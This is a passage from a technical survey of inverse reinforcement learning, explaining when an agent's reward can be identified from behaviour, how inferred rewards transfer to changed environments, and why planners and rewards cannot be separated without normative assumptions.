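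Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity in how a reward is written from ambiguity due to a lack of evidence. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change what an optimal agent does in any environment, so they treat all such versions as the same reward. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because it fits any behaviour, and they require their method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, which better experiments can reduce. For example, if an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to cell x, the experimenter cannot tell whether it also values cell y. If the experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, and the agent goes to y, then y has a reward too, and the distances constrain its size relative to the reward at x.

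An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will needs few experiments. The first step is to find the best and worst states by pairing the states off and letting the agent either remain in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. One experiment can include every pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter then compares every other state with a gamble. In state s, the agent can either stay for ever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Suppose the worst state has reward 0, the best 1 and s 0.3. The agent gambles when α is 0.5 and stays when α is 0.75, so the reward of s must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further experiment halves that interval, and the same experiment can test all the states at once. For 1,000 states, about ten experiments find the best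 state, ten more find the worst, and another ten determine every other state's reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst rewards. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε.

Few experimenters have this much control. When they can choose only from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh suggest always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. This greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. Amin and Singh tested the approach on simulated mazes of 100 cells, in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method using a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one cell by more than 5.

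Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, vary the task's reward instead of its dynamics. They assume that a person has the same private reward in every task, such as a driver's regard for pedestrians, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking successfully. To measure the private reward, the experimenter has the person choose in each state between staying and leaving permanently for a reference state worth 0. If the task subtracts 0.5 from a state's reward and the person still stays, the state is worth at least 0.5 to them. Searching all the states in parallel to precision ε takes a number of demonstrations that grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Because the task rewards are in known units, this method also recovers the scale of the private reward, which observing an optimal agent in different environments cannot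 do.

The guarantee weakens if someone else chooses the tasks. In that case, Amin and colleagues have a machine propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is significantly worse than what they would have done. The machine makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of states or features. But a machine that makes no more mistakes has not necessarily found the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more about the reward. The person's reward is known to within ε only once the machine could no longer make a mistake on any task.

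In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the experimenter chooses only the task rewards. The unknown reward can then be identified if the policies available in that environment vary enough in how they divide their time among the states. The less they vary in this respect, the larger the error that Amin and colleagues' bound allows.

### What a deadline adds

If the reward may change from step to step, a deadline doesn't make it identifiable. If the reward stays the same throughout, a deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor, because the agent has less future to consider as the deadline approaches, and none at the last step.

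Suppose the agent that earns 1 for staying in B starts in A and has two steps, with nothing counting after the second. At the last step, it is equally likely to stay or leave if it is in A, and it stays 73.1% of the time if it is in B. At the first step, it leaves A 63.6% of the time. The odds of leaving A differ between the two steps only because the agent has another step ahead of it at the first. The log odds rise from 0 to 0.558, which must be 0.9 times the difference in last-step value between B and A, so that difference is 0.62. The observer can use it to compare rewards across the two states, and again finds that staying in B is worth exactly 1 more than staying in A.

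Whether this works in larger worlds depends on how the agent can move through them. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer the question for environments without randomness. There, the probability that an entropy-maximising agent follows a path rises exponentially with the path's total reward. With unlimited data, we can therefore work out the total for every path from a given start, up to a constant. We can then find the reward of each step if the paths vary enough for the resulting linear equations to have a single solution.

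Kim and colleagues draw a graph whose points are pairs of states and actions, with an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If the agent can get from any point to any other and the deadline is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Such a graph is aperiodic if there is even one state in which the agent can remain. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who studies what mice value to build a maze in which the mouse can stay in place.

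In a periodic world, behaviour may not determine the reward. Suppose a commuter must travel every day between home and office, and chooses only whether to walk or drive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, suppose we add 9 to the reward for any journey that starts at home and subtract 10 from any that starts at the office. The discounted total of these changes depends only on the commuter's starting point and the number of journeys, so the changes don't affect the choice between walking and driving, and observing that choice can't reveal them.

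Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to environments with randomness, for an observer who knows the reward, if any, for the state in which the task ends. They use two conditions, both for a given starting state and a horizon of T steps:

- Full access means that if the agent chose at random among all its actions, it could be in any of the n states after T − 1 steps.
- Full action-rank concerns the expected discounted time that the agent spends in each state. Every sequence of actions gives one list of n such times, and n of these lists must be linearly independent.

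Together, these conditions ensure that the agent's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. If the first holds without the second, the reward remains ambiguous. In the two-step example, staying gives the discounted times (1.9, 0) in A and B, and switching gives (1, 0.9). These lists are independent and the agent can reach either state, so two steps were enough. The conditions can also hold when the agent cannot stay in place. Cao and colleagues describe a world of three states in which every move takes the agent to a different state, but it can return to its starting point in either two or three moves, and a horizon of seven steps suffices.

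The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so checking full action-rank directly soon becomes impractical. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give a test whose running time grows only polynomially. They applied it to a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15 steps, where moves sometimes go astray or fail, and found the reward identifiable from any starting cell. The reward was no longer identifiable when they removed the possibility of remaining in a cell. If the cells of such a grid are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so identification fails for the same reason as in the commuter example.

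### Assumptions in place of observations

An observer with one agent, one environment and no deadline can still get a unique answer by restricting the rewards under consideration. Behaviour could disprove only some of the restrictions in common use.

One restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. The difference between two actions in the same state must then come entirely from where they lead. In the two-state world with λ = 1, this gives two separate estimates of the same number:

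log [π(switch|A) / π(stay|A)] = γ(v(B) − v(A)) = log [π(stay|B) / π(switch|B)]

An agent that stays in A 80% of the time and in B 50% of the time fails this test, since the left-hand side is −1.39 and the right-hand side is 0, so no state-only reward can explain its behaviour. An agent that leaves A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time passes, with 1.39 on both sides, and its behaviour implies that B's reward exceeds A's by 1.54. Passing doesn't prove that the reward is state-only, because rewards that depend on the action fit this agent equally well.

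For larger worlds, Cao and colleagues show that observing one agent determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have the same expected value at the next state under every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that a second discount factor would determine a reward that depends on the action under exactly the same condition. Without randomness, the condition holds exactly when all the states are connected through chains of links, where two states are linked if the agent can go to either of them from some third state or from one of the two. If there is randomness, the actions must also be sufficiently varied. In a world with a single action, for example, every state might be linked to every other, but the agent makes no choices that could reveal its reward.

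The observer can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features. If the observer is sure that the agent earns something for staying in B and nothing for anything else, one agent's choices determine the amount exactly, because no potential shaping can change one such reward into another. Rolland and colleagues applied this restriction to the investment model in which they had previously failed to determine the reward. When they wrote the firm's reward as a weighted sum of its output, its existing capital after depreciation and its new investment, the two firms' behaviour determined the weights exactly. Shehab and colleagues show why even the additive constant can be determined. If no combination of the features is constant across all states and actions, adding a constant produces a reward outside the permitted set.

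Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models often fix the reward of one action, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. If a₀ is that action, the formula for the reward becomes

v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a₀) v(s′) = −λ log π(a₀|s)

This gives one equation per state, and because γ is less than 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The solution depends heavily on the choice of a₀. For the agent that stays 80% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the two choices of a₀ give these rewards.

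| State and action | R if staying earns 0 | R if switching earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.95 |
| A, switch | −5.62 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.43 |
| B, switch | 4.23 | 0 |

In the first column, leaving B is much more rewarding than staying there, and in the second it is less rewarding. Both columns reproduce the agent's frequencies exactly. For any frequencies, some reward with a zero for the chosen action fits them, so no amount of data on this agent in this environment could be evidence against either column.

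Adding a constant to every reward is like moving the zero on a temperature scale, because it changes no choice in a task whose length the agent cannot control. Economists call it a normalisation to fix one action's reward at the same value in every state, but this assumes that the action is equally rewarding everywhere. Evidence from a second discount factor can refute that assumption. For instance, the patient and impatient agents' choices together show that the reward for staying is 1 higher in B than in A. An analyst who had seen only the patient agent could have set both rewards to zero without contradiction.

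### How much data, and convergence to what

The results on pairs of agents assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. When the policies are estimated, even a value-distinguishing pair can be of little practical use. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the linear equations are, measured by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest (the smallest is always zero, because the equations leave additive constants undetermined). When this ratio is large, small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward.

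In the two-state world, calculating D divides the errors in the two measured numbers, 0.337 and −0.272, by the gap between the discount factors. If each number is off by up to 0.01, D is off by at most 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. When they are 0.9 and 0.89, the error can reach 1, which is more than D itself. Even an accuracy of 0.01 is hard to achieve, since after 10,000 visits to A, the estimated logarithm of the patient agent's probability of staying there still has a standard error of about 0.014.

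Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can mislead an observer about whether the reward is identifiable, because even a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated transitions. If the estimates are accurate to within ε, the matrix's second-smallest singular value must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

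Recent results on how fast estimates converge differ in what the estimates converge to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a fast rate for weighted sums of features, where the estimates converge to the weights that best reproduce the expert's behaviour. These are the true weights only if the expert maximises causal entropy for some weighted sum of those features and no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. In an environment without randomness, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. With randomness, it is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally efficient.

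The least-squares method in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* converges to one of the rewards that fit the expert's policy, chosen because it has the smallest average square when each state and action is weighted by how often the expert visits it. If the policy belongs to a class of limited complexity, the squared distance between the estimate and this reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the record. If the observer knows only that the soft Q-function is smooth, the rate depends on the number of dimensions in the state. For a function with about two derivatives, halving the squared distance takes roughly 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 11 times as much in ten. A matching lower bound holds even for an observer who already knows the shaping function, so this much data is needed because the policy must be estimated.

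For the agent that stays 80% of the time when in A and 50% of the time when in B, the representative assigns 0.34 to staying in A, −0.65 to leaving A, −0.17 to staying in B and −0.56 to leaving B. The estimate would approach these four numbers even if the true reward were the one that gives 9 more for leaving B than for staying.

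## Does an inferred reward still hold when the environment changes?

Suppose the switch in A breaks, so that choosing "switch" there leaves the agent in A. The agent is the one that stayed 80% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and its reward does not change. An observer who inferred a reward from the old behaviour can use that reward to predict the new behaviour.

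Both actions in A now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards can make the agent prefer one. If the observer chose the reward for v = (0, 0), staying earns −0.22 and switching earns −1.61. The gap of 1.39 makes staying e^1.39 ≈ 4 times as likely as switching, so the agent should still stay 80% of the time. If the observer chose the reward for v = (0, 10), staying earns −0.22 and switching earns −10.61. The gap of 10.39 makes staying more than 32,000 times as likely as switching, so the agent should stay more than 99.99% of the time.

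| Frequency of "stay" | v = (0, 0) | v = (0, 10) | v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, switch working | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| In A, switch broken | 80% | 99.997% | 0.05% |
| In B, switch in A working | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In B, switch in A broken | 50% | 60% | 0.07% |

The choices in B can change too, because an agent that moves to A can no longer return. In A, the gap is 1.39 + 0.9(v(B) − v(A)), and the old behaviour is compatible with any value of v(B) − v(A). So for every frequency strictly between 0 and 100%, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and predicts that frequency in A.

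Potential shaping preserves an agent's choices in every environment when the shaping term depends on where the agent lands. These rewards differ by potential shaping, but they depend only on the state and action, so they lead to different choices when the switch breaks. With v = (0, 10), the agent loses 10.61 by switching out of A, and 9 of that comes from the shaping term for arriving in B. If the 9 is a penalty for arriving in B, the agent avoids it when the switch is broken and stays in A 80% of the time, as it would with v = (0, 0). If it is a penalty for pressing the switch, the agent incurs it even when nothing happens. While the switch worked, pressing it always led to B, so the old behaviour could not show whether the penalty was for pressing the switch or for arriving in B.

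### Measuring how wrong a reward can be

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises with any change to the transition probabilities. They measure it with one of their STARC distances, calculated for the new environment. They first remove the part of each of the two rewards that shaping and S′-redistribution could change without affecting the ranking of policies. They then rescale each remainder to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them.

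We can picture each reward as an arrow of length 1. The distance between two rewards is 0 if their arrows point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 1, the maximum, if they point in opposite directions. In that last case, the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. When a policy is replaced with one that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the loss in true reward is at most a fixed multiple of the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies.

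Theorems 52 and 53 concern a change in the transition probabilities, possibly for only one action in one state. They apply to every behavioural model that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice and maximum causal entropy. By Theorem 52, rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old environment can have different optimal policies in the new one. By Theorem 53, for any observed behaviour, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. If one reward in such a pair is the true one and the observer has inferred the other, the inferred reward is almost as far from the true one as possible.

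Theorems 54 and 55 prove the same two results for a change in the discount factor, however slight. They require only that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next.

### Why a small change is enough

A reward inferred in one environment may not be even roughly right in a very similar one. Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges wrap around to explain why. In the old environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. In the new environment, every move goes where the agent intends.

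Suppose one reward gives 1 for every landing to the right, diagonal or not. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal landings. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for trying to move right. Once the floor is dry, the agent gains 1 for moving right under one reward and loses 1 under the other. (Landings to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, so trying to move up or down averages zero in either case.)

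The same trick works for a smaller change in the environment, but it requires larger numbers. If the floor is only slightly slippery and the agent slips 2% of the time, the second reward must give 99 for each diagonal landing, since 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1. The two rewards still disagree completely once the floor is dry.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or pass through an intermediate state. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the changes cancel. With γ = 0.89, they make the detour worth 900 − 890 = 10 more than before, which could easily reverse the agent's choice.

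### When similar environments are safe

The theorems place no limit on the size of the rewards. Suppose the switch in A fails only 1% of the time. The reward for v = (0, 10) then predicts that the agent will stay in A 81% of the time, which is close to the old 80%. A prediction above 99.99% requires something like v = (0, 1,000). An observer with grounds for ruling out such large rewards can therefore still make useful predictions in a similar environment.

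Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for rewards that depend only on the state and action. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave an entropy-maximising agent's behaviour the same form a flat space with one dimension per state. Two environments are similar in the relevant sense if their flat spaces point in nearly the same directions, and the angles between the spaces, called principal angles, measure this. If the inferred reward fits the expert's behaviour exactly, the loss from using it in a new environment is at most a constant times

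D² sin²(θ_max)

Here D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. If the angle is small, the loss is small. But the guarantee weakens as D grows and disappears if D has no limit, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorems.

Observing agents in two suitable environments can determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough to predict behaviour in any third environment. This result assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action and is the same in both environments. Suppose instead that an agent in state A earns 1 for landing in state B. Choosing "switch" then earns an average of 1 in an environment where the switch always works, but 0.8 in one where it works 80% of the time, so no single reward for switching fits both environments.

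### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Sometimes every reward that fits the old behaviour also gives the same behaviour in the new environment. For example, the agent with γ = 0.81 and the agent with the random override behave identically whenever they share a reward, so any reward that fits one agent's behaviour also predicts the other's perfectly.

Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test for entropy-maximising agents. Every reward that fits the experts in two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. To check this, they add the third environment to the matrix they use to test whether the reward is identifiable. The matrix's rank must rise by exactly n, the number of states. If it rises by more, some reward that fits both experts leads to suboptimal behaviour in the third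 environment.

An inferred reward can still hold in a new environment even when the full reward can't be identified. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around and the state includes the wind's direction. The agent can't influence the wind, so its full reward is not identifiable. But after observing four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, they could train an optimal agent for any other distribution, and observing more experts didn't help. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of possible wind directions.

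In one model of corporate investment, any reward that fitted the behaviour of firms facing volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 correctly predicted investment at a volatility of 0.6.

They also show when behaviour under two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour under any other in the same environment. This holds if one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. An action that changes nothing always meets this condition.

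### Learning from a limited record

Even when two environments pass the rank test for identification, an observer with a limited record of behaviour can infer the wrong reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an expert prefers one of two states. In one environment, its actions have no effect on which state comes next. In the other, a single action in a single state changes the probability of the next state by β. The pair passes the test for every β above zero, but if β is tiny, the expert's preference barely affects its behaviour, and a reward with the opposite sign fits both records almost as well. A machine that pursued the opposite reward would do badly in a third environment where actions do affect the next state.

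They address this by measuring how different the two environments are, using principal angles. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment. The second, θ₂, is small if some other change to the reward has almost no effect on the experts' behaviour in both. If each expert's performance under the inferred reward is within ε̂ of the best possible, the loss from using that reward in any environment is at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2). When θ₂ is small, halving it makes this bound about four times as large.

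Tests on a windy grid used one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. Stronger winds increased θ₂ and made the inferred reward work better in new conditions. But the guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards no larger than 1, one factor in its constant is e^20, or about 485 million.

An observer who can choose where to watch the expert can learn more from a limited number of demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer with a fixed list of environments and an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights, then repeatedly picks the environment that is expected to provide the most new information.

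Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. The other is a bias from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but would not show up in any environment on the list. More demonstrations can't reduce this bias, and its upper bound grows with the square of the largest weights the observer allows.

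They tested several methods on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then evaluated in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's largest loss across those environments, averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" lists, all pairs of environments differed by about the same amount.

| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
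|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most informative environment from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Going through the list in turn, then choosing | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Going through the list in turn throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Inferring a reward from a single environment worked worse than copying the expert there. The expected advantage of a reward over a copied policy, that it carries over better to new conditions, appeared only when the observer had seen several environments. In a separate test with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as going through the list did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert wanders at random through such a maze, the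 observer can infer that all the accessible places are equally rewarding.

If some ambiguity remains, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes making the choice that does best under the least favourable reward that fits the data. With the broken switch, this approach would again need a limit on the size of the rewards, because without one, either action in A could be arbitrarily worse than the other.

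### Solving both environments together

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who has demonstrations from a source environment and wants a good policy for a target environment. The observer also has records of how the target environment responds to actions, but these include neither rewards nor expert behaviour. The usual approach is to estimate the reward from the source demonstrations, then treat it as known when finding a policy for the target. Any error in the estimate passes directly into the second step.

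Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. Their minimax method looks for values that satisfy the equations even when an opposing function gives the remaining errors the least favourable weights. Solving everything at once largely cancels the effect of small errors left over from fitting the source equations, but it does not remove errors caused by having too little data on how either environment works.

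The method requires several assumptions:

- The two environments share a reward that depends only on the state and action.
- The source expert chooses exactly as the entropy-based model assumes, with known discount factors and temperatures.
- The data cover the situations that matter for the target policy.
- The observer fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, to select one reward from those that fit.

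Hao and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They created the target environment by changing how patients' conditions progress, and gave it a different discount factor and temperature. Each method had 25,000 episodes from the target and as few as 2,500 from the source. The results below are for 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05, averaged over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each. The offset version starts from the two-step solution and learns a correction to it.

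| Measure (lower is better) | Two steps | Solved together | Offset version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in target state values | 83.38 | 6.74 | 6.42 |
| Squared error in target Q-values | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |
| Loss from following the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Solving the environments together reduced the error in the state values by 92%, but it improved the policy by only about 2%. At the two higher temperatures tested, the policy improved by about 4% and 1%. A policy depends on how the actions in each state compare, so large errors in the values can lead to few bad choices. The offset version's reward was more than three times as inaccurate as the two-step method's, but its policies were equally good.

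The errors in the table are all measured against the reward the observer chose by fixing one action's reward, here the reward for giving no treatment. Hao and colleagues do not try to show that such a choice is correct. If it is wrong, even a perfect solution of the equations can give the wrong policy for the target. In the two-state world, an observer who sets the reward for staying to zero will predict that the agent stays in A 99.6% of the time once the switch breaks, while one who sets the reward for switching to zero will predict 72%.

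## What if the agent does not choose in the way the method assumes?

The results on identification and transfer assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. But people forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs, and many of their mistakes are too systematic to be treated as random noise around the best choice. An observer who allows for this has to use a single record of behaviour to infer both what the agent wants and how it turns those wants into action.

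### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define an agent's planner p as a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) is the policy the observer sees.

Suppose again that the agent in the two-state world switches out of A and stays in B. Several very different pairs fit:

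- A rational planner, which picks the best policy, with a reward of 1 for staying in B.
- An anti-rational planner, which picks the worst policy, with a reward of −1 for staying in B.
- An indifferent planner, which switches out of A and stays in B whatever the reward is, with any reward at all.

The indifferent planner shows that every reward fits every policy. The anti-rational planner shows more specifically that, for every planner and reward that fit a policy, another pair with the opposite reward fits equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p treats its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy.

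Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help. If someone swaps the controls in B, the rational agent that wants to stay there and the anti-rational agent that wants to avoid it both learn to press "switch". Amin and Singh could determine a reward from their experiments only because they assumed the agent was optimal.

Because of this ignorance, a machine that has to act on the agent's behalf can lose a lot of reward. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that γ is 0.9 and that the machine starts in A. The most it could lose is 20, by collecting −1 at every step when it could have collected 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals: whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum. To prove this for the world described here, take a reward of 1 for staying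 in A and −1 for everything else. The best policy then collects 10 and the worst −10. If the machine's policy collects x, it loses 10 − x under this reward function and 10 + x under the opposite one. The two losses add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a shopper buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. In one pair, the shopper is rational and wants the product whenever the advertisement has appeared. In another, the shopper never wanted it and the advertisement overrode their judgement. Both pairs predict the purchase, but a machine that adopts the first will infer that showing more such advertisements serves the shopper.

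### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

The anti-rational planner looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't dismiss it by preferring simple explanations, the way scientists often choose among theories that fit the data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

They first show that no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that produces such a pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero, and needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each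 action the policy takes and 0 for every other. Negating both parts of the second pair gives a third. According to Proposition 7, the complexity of all three is within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that fits. According to Proposition 8, (p, R) and (−p, −R) also have nearly the same complexity, since two minus signs turn one into the other.

Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which one symbol stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations such as negation have short programs, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

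They also believe that the right pair, the one that matches our considered judgements about a person's biases, is much more complex than the absurd ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count heavily against it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair 100 bits longer than its rivals starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. All the pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, so no data could change that ratio.

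This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is qualitative. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of every such effect. The policy may already include these effects, since they show up in behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that separating bias from preference takes further information, because people disagree about what counts as bias. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

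Even if the conjecture is false and the right pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would not single it out, because its counterpart with the opposite reward is about as simple too.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Taking account of a program's running time still leaves the indifferent planner among the simplest. Measuring only the reward's simplicity favours a reward of zero, and measuring only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but another absurd pair can still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

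### Ways to rule pairs out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The standard models already make one such assumption by requiring λ in the softmax formula to be positive, which excludes agents that seek what they dislike. No observation of behaviour justifies this requirement, because reversing the signs of both Q and λ leaves every probability the same.

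People seem to rely on such assumptions when they interpret one another. They often agree about what a third person wants and where that person went wrong, and they could not do so using only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

A method can assume that the agent's mistakes belong to a short list, which is a weaker assumption than near-perfect rationality. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015, inferring people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, which can make preferences reverse as a reward draws near. But any mistake missing from the list will look like a preference.

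Evidence from inside the agent could also separate pairs that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Bob could beat it only with a pair of tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Both rewards explain the call, although they are exact opposites.

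If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above one half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. Even then, we would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents what its name suggests. If Alice were human, we would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain. We could instead watch Alice play a hand with Bob's cards visible, but to interpret the result we would again have to assume that she was trying to get the outcome that followed.

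The observer can also learn the planner from tasks whose reward is known. If people play chess for a prize, we know what they are trying to achieve, and we can learn how they plan from their mistakes. Their games rule out the anti-rational planner, which predicts that they will try to lose. The observer can then use the learned planner to infer what the same people want in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested a two-step approach of this kind in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges. The approach also has to assume that people plan in the same way when the observer doesn't know their reward, because a planner that is rational at chess and anti-rational everywhere else would fit the chess games just as well.

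### How much error the standard models tolerate

No behavioural model will describe people perfectly, so the practical question is how wrong a model can be before the method infers the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate answer this for the three standard models. They call a model robust to a certain error if, whatever the true reward, every reward the method could infer despite that error is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

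| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, if the agent takes the best actions most often | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong temperature only |

If the observer needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann-rational model finds them whenever the agent gives every action some probability and the most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones (Theorem 56). This holds whether the agent chooses the best action 51% or 99% of the time, and even if it is more careful in some states than in others.

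A maximum-causal-entropy agent doesn't always meet this condition. Suppose it must choose between a restaurant with one dish, worth 1, and a restaurant with ten dishes, worth 0.5 each. The first restaurant is the better choice. But if λ is 1, the bonus for spreading its choices over ten dishes raises the soft value of the second restaurant to 0.5 + log 10 ≈ 2.8, and with γ = 0.9 the agent goes there 84% of the time. An observer who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the second restaurant served better food.

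Under both noisy models, a wrong temperature is the only error that leaves the full ranking correct (Theorems 57 and 59). The agent's temperature can depend on the reward in any way, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent earns 1 for staying in B and nothing for anything else, and its temperature is 1 in A but 2 in B, perhaps because B is distracting. When in B, it stays 72% of the time, instead of the 87% expected at a temperature of 1. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 in both states will conclude that leaving B loses half as much reward as it really does. The best policy under the inferred reward is still to go to B and stay. But for an agent that starts in A, the inferred reward values moving back and forth between the states 4.5 higher than remaining in A, although the agent earns nothing either way.

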